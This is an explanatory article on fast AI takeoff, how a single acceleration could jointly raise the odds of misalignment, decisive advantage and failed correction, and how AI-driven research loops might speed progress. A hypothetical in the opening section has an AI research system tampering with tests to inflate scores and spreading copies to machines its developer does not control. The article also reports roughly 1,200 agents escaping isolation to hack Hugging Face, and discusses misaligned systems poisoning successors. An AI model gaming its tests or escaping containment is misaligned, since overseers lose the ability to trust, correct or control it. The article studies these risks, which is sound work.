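# Fast AI takeoff as a common cause of misalignment, decisive advantage and failed correction

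## What is a fast takeoff, and which steps of the AI risk argument is it said to affect?

In writing on AI risk, a takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, while a gradual one takes years, with weaker systems in wide use before stronger ones exist. The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task could design a still better machine, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The idea has since become a practical concern, because AI systems now do most of the programming at the companies that develop AI, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and those companies aim to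 automate all of their research.

Takeoff speed matters because of its role in the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. That argument usually has three steps. The first is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The second is decisive advantage, which means enough superiority over all rivals to impose one's will on the world. The third is failed correction, in which people do not notice the danger, or notice it but fail to retrain, restrict, replace or shut down the system in time.

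Suppose a company trains a system to do AI research and scores it on how much its experiments improve the next model. The system learns to pursue high scores, and it tampers with the tests when honest research doesn't raise them. The company puts thousands of copies to work on a successor, which inherits the flaw, and then on the model after that. Within half a year, its newest model is far better than any rival's at finding security holes, persuading people and planning. Engineers noticed odd test results in the second month, but they were still arguing about the cause when a new generation replaced the model they were studying. By the time they agree on a fix, copies are running on machines the company does not control. If the same events took eight years, the engineers would have time to settle their argument, rivals would have time to catch up, and the public would probably have already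 encountered the flaw in a less dangerous product.

### Three ways to measure the speed

The oldest measure of takeoff speed is clock time. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long machines would take to go from human-level to radically superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists his categories: minutes to days is fast, months or years is moderate, and decades or centuries is slow. A takeoff lasting a few months is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms, though many people would now call it fast.

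The measured length of a takeoff also depends on the starting point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND survey that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, collects eight definitions of advanced general AI. One requires a system to do most human professions as well as a typical person, and another requires it to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI could meet the first definition years before the second, so measuring from the first can make the same takeoff look much longer.

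In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise, it is fast. Even a slow takeoff would mean growth averaging about 19% a year over those four years, roughly six times the usual rate. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker but already very useful AI systems would come first.

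A newer measure, the speed-up factor, is the number of years of AI progress, at the recent pace, that fit into one calendar year. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion in these terms, as an AI-driven acceleration that turns years of advances into months or less. In one of their calculations, progress becomes ten times faster, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe the same kind of compression on a larger scale as "a century in a decade".

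A speed-up factor means little without the period it covers. Chan and colleagues start from training efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability. Software advances have lately doubled this efficiency about every four and a half months. At that pace, nine doublings would take about 40 months, but in their calculation the nine doublings take about 17. The average speed-up over those 17 months is therefore only about 2.4, while the speed-up at the end is more than ten. Chan and colleagues concede in a note that they have no precise test for when an intelligence explosion is under way.

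These measures can classify the same history differently. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose the non-AI part stays fixed at 100 units a year while AI output grows tenfold annually. If AI produces 0.1, 1 and 10 units in three successive years, world output rises only from 100.1 to 110. About a month later, a one-year doubling begins, from 112.5 to 225. Output rose by only an eighth over the four years before that doubling, so Christiano's test classes this takeoff as fast. Yet the technology may have improved at a constant rate throughout, which is a speed-up factor of one, and AI may have taken five years to go from human level to far beyond it.

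A reply under the post, apparently Christiano's own, puts the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff near a tripling of AI output each year. At that rate, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output equals human output (100 plus 100) and ends when AI output is three times human output (100 plus 300). In the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to 100, which together with ordinary growth in human output more than doubles the total. The writer gave a fast takeoff a 40–50% chance on this test, but placed almost all of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary, and added that the classification could depend on how one values AI research relative to other mental work.

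The two definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. A company's models might go from human level to far beyond it in four months, through research inside the company, but take years to raise world output much because that requires factories, licences and trained staff. This would be a fast takeoff by the speed-up factor but may well be a slow one by Christiano's test. Sarma and colleagues note this possibility, and that some people find it particularly worrying because outsiders would see so little of the takeoff.

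The economic test is probably the least useful of these measures for the three-step argument. Whether people can find and fix a fault in a model in time depends on how much calendar time they have and how soon the next model arrives, and output statistics measure neither. But if AI has already doubled world output once, governments will at least have warning that something large is happening.

### What speed is not

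The speed of a takeoff is separate from the date at which powerful AI arrives. A takeoff could begin in 2027 and last fifteen years, or begin in 2060 and last three weeks. Sarma and colleagues observe that even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which powerful AI arrives very early, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. People confuse speed with date partly because those who expect an early arrival often expect a fast takeoff too. In the RAND classification, those who expect general AI by the early 2030s also tend to expect AI-driven research to shorten what follows. In one sense, a gradual takeoff even brings the upheaval forward, since weaker systems would transform the economy before the strongest ones exist.

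A fast takeoff also doesn't require a discontinuity, which is a jump in capability between one system and the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies growth in which the rate of improvement depends on the ability *A* already reached. If the rate is proportional to *A*, growth is exponential. If the rate equals *A* log *A*, growth eventually outpaces every exponential, but the curve never becomes vertical. Starting from 2, a quantity growing at this rate reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, without any jumps. A discontinuity can also occur without a fast takeoff, since a company might find one trick that raises ability sharply and then return to its old pace.

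Smooth progress inside a company can look like a series of jumps from outside. If the company releases a model every six months while progressing at ten times the ordinary rate, each model is five years of ordinary progress ahead of the last. Ord lists these larger jumps as one of the dangers, because society would lose the chance to learn from the harmful effects of systems of intermediate power.

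Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across firms, governments and infrastructure, is a separate process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when widely used products contain it; and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between them vary widely. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after firms first adopted it, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Some of the danger does not depend on diffusion, because internal deployment, the developer's use of a model inside the company, is enough for the model to work on its own successor.

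### The claim that one acceleration affects every step

The paper by Chan and colleagues, which appeared on 28 September 2026, is the clearest recent statement that a single acceleration would raise several risks at once. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They regard an intelligence explosion as far from certain, as Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an “intelligence explosion”*. The warning carries some weight because some of the authors help run the companies it concerns, but measurements are still missing, and Chan and colleagues say that only the companies can provide many of them.

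One of their worries is that capabilities would grow faster than society can steer or adapt to them. Some defences would speed up along with the threats, as in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital. Defence is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

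They also expect human oversight to weaken. As people do less of the research, they lose the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix faults. A misaligned system could then "poison" the development of its successors or get around the measures meant to contain it. As an example of getting around containment, they cite the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

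Their remaining worry is about power. They argue that checks within and between states, companies and branches of government work only as long as nobody is vastly better than everyone else at making plans and carrying them out. An intelligence explosion might let a state turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. A summary of the paper by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has the same title and applies the point to modest leads in AI capability generally.

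These worries only partly match the steps of misalignment, decisive advantage and failed correction. They give the most support to failed correction, since less time and weaker oversight both directly make it harder to correct a system. When Chan and colleagues discuss decisive advantage, they mostly mean human actors, such as a state or a group with privileged access to the best models. In the three-step argument, the AI system usually prevails, and a government that dominates the world with obedient AI is a different danger. Misalignment gets the least support. Chan and colleagues explain how a fault could go unnoticed and how one misaligned system could corrupt the next, but they say little about why fast progress would make the original fault more likely.

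Ord gives a shorter version of much the same list. Faster progress would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research and deliberation inside the company. It could give a single unaligned system the chance to corrupt every later one. It would also widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Ord's list is useful corroboration but not a second body of evidence, because it is a short motivating passage in a paper about growth equations, and Ord thanks one of Chan's co-authors for discussions. Neither paper puts probabilities on the links or calculates their combined effect.

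Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the links might not hold. AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Capabilities could spread to rivals, which would preserve the checks on power. AI could also speed up safety research and help society steer and adapt faster.

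One position is that a fast takeoff makes misalignment, a decisive advantage and failed correction all more likely, so that they tend to occur together. Another accepts only some of these links. For example, a person might agree that oversight of automated research would fail, yet expect rivals to stay close enough that nobody gains a decisive advantage, or expect slow deployment to leave time for correction. Speed could also make one of the steps less likely. If automated research improves alignment more than it improves capabilities, a fast takeoff would produce better-aligned systems, and misalignment would be least likely in the scenarios where a decisive advantage is most likely.

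## How does a common cause change the probability of catastrophe?

A common cause is one factor that changes the probability of several events, so that they tend to occur together. Suppose a city has a 10% chance of a power cut on a given day and a 10% chance of a phone outage. Multiplying gives a 1% chance of both, but if storms cause most power cuts and most phone outages, the true figure is far higher. If fast takeoff similarly makes misalignment, decisive advantage and failed correction more likely, someone could estimate each probability correctly and still underestimate the chance of all three.

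The correct way to combine the three is the chain rule. Writing *M* for misalignment, *D* for decisive advantage and *C* for failed correction:

P(*M* and *D* and *C*) = P(*M*) × P(*D*, given *M*) × P(*C*, given *M* and *D*)

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance that all three steps happen, even if the steps influence each other. But the second probability must be estimated only for futures in which misalignment has already happened, and the third only for those in which misalignment and a decisive advantage have both happened. Estimating each probability alone and using P(*M*) × P(*D*) × P(*C*) is safe only if the steps are independent.

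### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith applied the chain rule to AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a widely reviewed report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The report considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Its argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and the probability of each is conditional on the premises before it.

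The table below compares Carlsmith's numbers with two other sets. One comes from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who explains in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he picked his quickly and to the nearest 5%. The other consists of medians that the forecasting company Good Judgment collected in 2023 from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events.

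| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
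| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **Product** | **about 5%** | **about 69%** | **about 0.2%** |

Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. Low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing the change gives no new numbers for the premises, so the increase isn't evidence that he had found a stronger connection between them.

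He also warned that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, because they may find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true. The superforecasters may have done this, since their overall estimate of the chance that all six premises hold was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. But the gap could also come from using medians, because multiplying a group's median answers doesn't generally give the median of its members' products.

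### The dispute over multiplying stages

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably pictured the late stages of the campaign he expected, rather than one in which Trump had already beaten expectations four times.

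One famous failure, chosen because it failed, can't show how often the method fails. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's calculation about cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later). Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he wanted to see more examples of people using the approach before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter quoted in the same discussion recalled that the best forecasters in a large prediction tournament multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time.

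The argument resumed over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer, a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, put the chance of building superintelligent agents at 90%. He gave a 30% chance that ordinary training would fail to align them, 30% that better methods would fail too, 40% that people wouldn't catch the danger and shut the systems down, and 80% that the systems could defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. He defended this figure by saying he had conditioned each stage on the failure of the earlier ones. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, answered that intending to condition doesn't guarantee doing it well enough.

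It is hard to tell from the numbers alone who is right. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, which should make the better methods more likely to fail too. The second 30% might already include that adjustment, and the blogger might otherwise have given the better methods only a 15% chance of failing. A reader can't check this unless the blogger says what the number would have been without the earlier failure.

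Splitting a forecast into stages can also raise the estimated probability of catastrophe. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable for any one year. Multiplying those probabilities gives a 63% chance that humanity dies by the end of the century. The forecaster has ignored that surviving ninety years would be strong evidence that the ninety-first is safe. Multiplying is still valid if each year's probability is conditioned on having survived the earlier years.

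### Where takeoff speed enters

Carlsmith doesn't assume a fast takeoff and thinks serious risk exists without one, but speed affects his fourth and fifth premises. He gives the fourth only 65% partly because he expects warning shots, meaning early misbehaviour by systems still weak enough to correct, and thinks people may respond to them. Rapid progress would leave less time between those warnings and the arrival of dangerous systems. On the fifth premise, he doubts that a trillion dollars of damage must grow into a total loss of human power, "especially in slower take-off scenarios". He also says that rapid progress would cause more upheaval in general and turn a lead of a few months into a larger advantage in ability.

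Speed plays a smaller role in Carlsmith's case for the third premise, the one that corresponds most closely to misalignment. He mentions that a rapidly changing world makes a system's behavior harder to predict, but most of his reasons concern how training works and how well people understand its results.

The 65% and the 40% are therefore averages over fast and slow takeoffs, and each case should be weighted by its probability given the earlier premises. Suppose Carlsmith thought a fast takeoff had a one-in-four chance at the outset. By the fifth premise, he is considering only futures in which warnings have failed to prevent enormous damage. Fast takeoffs should make up more than a quarter of those futures, so the figure he would give for a fast takeoff should get more than a quarter of the weight in his estimate. He doesn't separate the two cases in his explanations, so it's unclear how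 far he made this adjustment.

Soares thought the adjustment should be large. He expected few systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, partly because he was more inclined to expect rapid gains in capability. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking about revising the fifth premise to link damage on that scale more strongly to a complete loss of human power.

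Open Philanthropy also published a table of the main objections and probabilities from twelve outside reviewers, whose overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Soares gave the highest. His entry lists the narrow range of capability that would produce serious but still correctable warnings. It also lists rapid or discontinuous takeoff and the ease of gaining a decisive advantage as possible background disagreements. Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated 0.5% and considered correction relatively easy unless AI improved itself explosively or many systems kept up a deception for a long time. Both reviewers thus connected correction with speed. It is unclear how much of the gap between their estimates comes from speed, since Aschenbrenner also gave only a 25% chance to the first premise and 50% to the last.

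In the exchange with Carlsmith, Soares argued that worlds that pass the first few stages "likely contain some underlying force" that connects all the stages. Carlsmith's candidates for that force were a fast or concentrated takeoff, general incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that Yudkowsky "is right about stuff in general". Discovering that Yudkowsky is right would raise a person's estimates for several steps together, even though his being right wouldn't cause anything, and a correct calculation has to allow for that too. Carlsmith saw much less connection between how hard alignment is and how well society responds. He also suggested making whatever factor connects the premises a premise of its own.

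### A worked example

To apply that remedy to takeoff speed, suppose that a fast takeoff has probability 0.3 and that every other takeoff counts as slow. Assume also that the three steps are independent given the takeoff speed. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| | If fast | If slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| Decisive advantage | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Failed correction | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

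Each average weights the fast case by 0.3 and the slow case by 0.7. For misalignment, that is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39. Someone who estimated each step separately and perfectly would get these three averages, and their product is 0.039.

The true probability is about twice the product of the three steps' average probabilities. All three steps occur with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24 in a fast takeoff and 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.009 in a slow one. Weighting these by the chances of a fast and a slow takeoff gives 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.009 = 0.078. About 92% of that risk comes from fast takeoffs, although a fast takeoff has only a 30% chance of happening.

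The chain rule gives the same answer, but it requires large adjustments to the later probabilities. Misalignment is twice as likely in a fast takeoff, so learning that it has happened raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 0.3 to 0.46. This raises the probability of a decisive advantage from 0.22 to 0.28. Given both misalignment and a decisive advantage, the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.81, and the probability of failed correction is 0.71 instead of 0.45. The product 0.39 × 0.28 × 0.71 is again 0.078, allowing for rounding. Few people would adjust 0.45 to 0.71 by intuition, so it helps to include takeoff speed as a separate factor.

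For any two of the steps, a short formula shows what speed contributes. If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, then the chance of both steps exceeds the product of their averages by:

*p* × (1 − *p*) × (fast minus slow for one step) × (fast minus slow for the other)

For decisive advantage and failed correction, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.042, which raises the chance of both from 0.099 to 0.141. If speed makes one step more likely and the other less likely, the result is negative, and multiplying the averages overstates the risk. The result is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, because speed connects the estimates only when it is uncertain. Someone who is certain of a fast takeoff can therefore calculate the risk by ordinary multiplication, which gives 0.24 in this example.

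Assuming independence within each speed probably understates the combined probability, because a system that already has a decisive advantage can defeat later attempts to correct it, whatever the speed of the takeoff. If a decisive advantage always meant failed correction, the combined probability would be 0.111. However the three events are connected, the probability that all of them happen can't exceed the probability of the least likely one, which is 0.22 here. With estimates as high as Soares's, the product of the three probabilities is already close to its upper limit, so a common cause can add little.

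### Changing one link

The doubling depends on speed making every step more likely. If speed had no effect on misalignment, and its probability were 0.39 in both cases, the three averages and their product would stay the same, but the combined probability would fall from 0.078 to 0.055.

A fast takeoff could also go with easier alignment, perhaps because automated research improves safety methods too. If the probability of misalignment is 0.3 in a fast takeoff and 0.43 in a slow one, the average is again about 0.39, but the combined probability drops to 0.045. That is still above the 0.039 obtained by multiplying the averages, because a fast takeoff still makes a decisive advantage and failed correction likely together. Multiplying the averages would overstate the danger only if the probability of misalignment in a fast takeoff fell below about 0.24, with the average unchanged.

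Speed's effects on correction and decisive advantage matter at least as much as its effect on misalignment. With misalignment back at 0.6 and 0.3, removing the effect on correction lowers the combined probability to 0.050. Removing the effect on decisive advantage lowers it to 0.046, the largest drop from removing any single effect, because a decisive advantage was five times as likely in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. Separate estimates could therefore understate the risk by half, by a seventh or not at all, depending on how much speed raises or lowers the probability of each step. It is disputed whether speed makes misalignment more or less likely.

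## How could AI progress become that fast?

The worked example assumed a 30% chance of a fast takeoff without explaining what would speed up AI progress so much. Most accounts rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Such a loop can run through software, chip design or chip production.

The software loop is the quickest. Suppose a company has a model that can do the whole job of its researchers. The company runs many copies of the model, which suggest changes to its algorithms and training data, test them on small models and keep the ones that work. The next model is a better researcher or needs less compute to run, so the same chips support more research, and the cycle repeats. Because nobody has to build anything physical, this loop could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates without more chips. It is also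 the loop most likely to concentrate power, because a single company can run it on machines it already has.

The company could run many copies because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Eth and Davidson estimated in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the computers needed to train a leading model at that time could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. The first models able to do the whole job might need to think for a very long time about each task, which would reduce the benefit at first.

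In the chip design loop, AI helps engineers design chips that do more computing per dollar, and the extra computing power is used to build better AI. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that, from 2006 to 2022, each doubling of cumulative research spending on graphics chips halved the price of computing about five times, though they think this may be too high. But factories must make each new chip, and data centres must install it, before it can help train AI. The chip production loop is slower still, because AI and robots would have to help build more chip factories and power stations. Both loops would add to whatever the software loop achieved.

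### When progress feeds on itself

Replacing human researchers with AI would speed up progress once. Whether progress then keeps getting faster depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

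Economists have a standard equation for this. Writing *S* for the level of software and *R* for research effort, and leaving out constants:

growth rate of *S* = *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

The growth rate is proportional, as in "10% a month". The exponent λ describes how the growth rate scales with research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. λ is lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once software is twice as good.

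While humans do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire people. When AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises in step with *S*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Replacing *R* with *S* gives:

growth rate of *S* = *S*^λ × *S*^(−β) = *S*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for speeding up as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. Each doubling of software multiplies the time for the next doubling by 2^(β − λ). With λ = 1, this factor is 0.89 when *r* = 1.2 and 1.35 when *r* = 0.7.

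The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 9.9 months | 53 months |
| 1 | equally long | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

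Even with an *r* of 0.7, software becomes 32 times as efficient in ten months. Eth and Davidson compare this with the yearly improvement in leading AI systems around 2025, which included the gains from more and better chips. The software improvement would happen when AI could already do all AI research, so a takeoff could be fast even if progress slowed throughout.

For any *r* above 1, the equation eventually fails because it predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time. With an *r* of 1.2, that time is about nine months. Ord shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each round of the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round includes a training run of at least a few weeks, this can't happen, though growth may still be extremely fast.

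### Estimating *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research. When software and research effort both grow steadily, the two terms in the equation must cancel, so *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

The research group Epoch AI made this calculation for image recognition, using the number of researchers as a measure of effort. Its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also list Epoch's estimates for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), the amount of data that game-playing systems need to learn (1.6) and programs that solve logic puzzles (3.5). The image-recognition estimate is based on the resources needed to train a system rather than run one, and the number of researchers doesn't account for how good they are.

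Eth and Davidson then adjusted for two kinds of gains that these figures leave out. Better ways of using a finished model add to the gains from better training algorithms, and some improvements let AI do new things instead of doing old things with less compute. They thought each of these might as much as double *r*, so they guessed that it was between 1 and 4. They lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because chips had become more plentiful throughout the period they studied. That range includes both explosion and fizzle, so the historical evidence doesn't settle the question.

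The reduction is necessary because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling labour while computing power stays fixed makes progress only 1.46 times as fast. Applying the labour exponent to the growth equation multiplies *r* by 0.55, so an *r* of 2 falls to 1.1, just above the threshold, and an *r* of 1.5 falls to about 0.8.

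The form of that formula matters as much as its exponents, because it implies that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. That would be wrong if ideas are worthless without large experiments, since a million additional AI researchers would then mostly be waiting for computing power. Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could avoid much of this wait. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and careful researchers waste fewer experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power.

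Past algorithmic progress may also look faster than it would have with fixed chips, because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with three times the computing power it used in 2025. The old algorithms would have needed 3.3 times the computing power of the 2026 run to match the result, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. But with only 2025's computing power, the new algorithms give a 2.5-fold gain.

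Davidson thinks this effect is small and unlikely to prevent an explosion, but in his example it cuts the growth rate of software by about a quarter. A correction of that size would lower an estimated *r* of 1.2 to 0.9, so it matters when the estimate is this close to 1.

The other bottleneck Eth and Davidson examine is training time. The largest training runs take months, which could delay each new generation even if researchers develop new ideas quickly. But they argue that a company can use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, it can finish a two-month run in 20 days and still train a system with the equivalent of ten times as much computing power. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

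### How fast, and for how long?

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, turns these considerations into probabilities. It begins at the moment when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and it keeps the number of chips fixed from then on. Three parameters mainly determine what happens next:

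- **Initial speed-up.** Full automation makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research.** After that, *r* lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Distance to the limits.** Software can become between a million and ten thousand trillion times (10^6 to 10^16) as efficient before no further improvement is possible. *r* falls towards zero as software approaches that limit.

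They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each parameter, calculates the resulting progress and counts how often each outcome occurs. More than three years of AI progress happened in under a year in about 60% of runs, and more than ten years of progress did in about 20%. More than three years of progress happened within four months in about 40% of runs, and more than ten years did in about 10%.

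The 60% depends heavily on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently provided half of all AI progress, so producing three years of AI progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. A sixfold speed-up that lasted a year without increasing would be enough, and about 60% of their assumed range for the initial speed-up is above six.

Evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. In one survey, five researchers estimated speed-ups of 2 to 20 times for AI progress as a whole. In another, researchers thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by 40%, which suggests chips matter less than one might expect.

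Davidson and Houlden warn that their model is very basic, that all the parameters are highly uncertain and that their estimate of the distance to the limits involves a lot of guesswork. They say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They are more confident that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as today and might be ten times, but wouldn't be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new kind of AI.

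The probabilities also assume that full automation has already happened and that nobody pauses to check what the systems are doing. Someone who expects no pauses and thinks full automation has a 50% chance of happening within some period would put the chance of three years of progress in one year at about 30%, or higher if partial automation could also produce that pace. Keeping the number of chips fixed makes the estimates too low, since companies would probably keep buying more.

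### Evidence from inside the companies

In 2025, the argument relied mostly on historical trends in other fields. AI companies have since published data on their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, which Anthropic also considers somewhat too high.

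One of Anthropic's tests resembles a small piece of AI research. Claude gets code that trains a small model and must make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results are useful for comparing models, but the 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic cautions against reading it as a speed-up in real training.

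Choosing what to work on is harder to automate than making code faster. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

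These were moments when the human had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than researchers. In another 127 cases where the human's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% still suggests improving judgement, although one Claude model was grading others.

A later measurement covers the whole research process. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. A Chinese news article, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method and results. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026, and Claude rated how far AI had automated each kind of task. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a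 task from a general instruction while people only supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work entirely alone.

AI leading 26% of the work would not by itself speed up research much. If those tasks had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would still take as long as before. AI also helps with the rest, so the real gain is probably larger. But the steps that remain slow limit the overall speed, and Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

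Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. This makes it more plausible that software alone could drive rapid progress. It doesn't show that companies would have found the same algorithms with a fixed stock of chips, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

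### Has the loop already started?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this question. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

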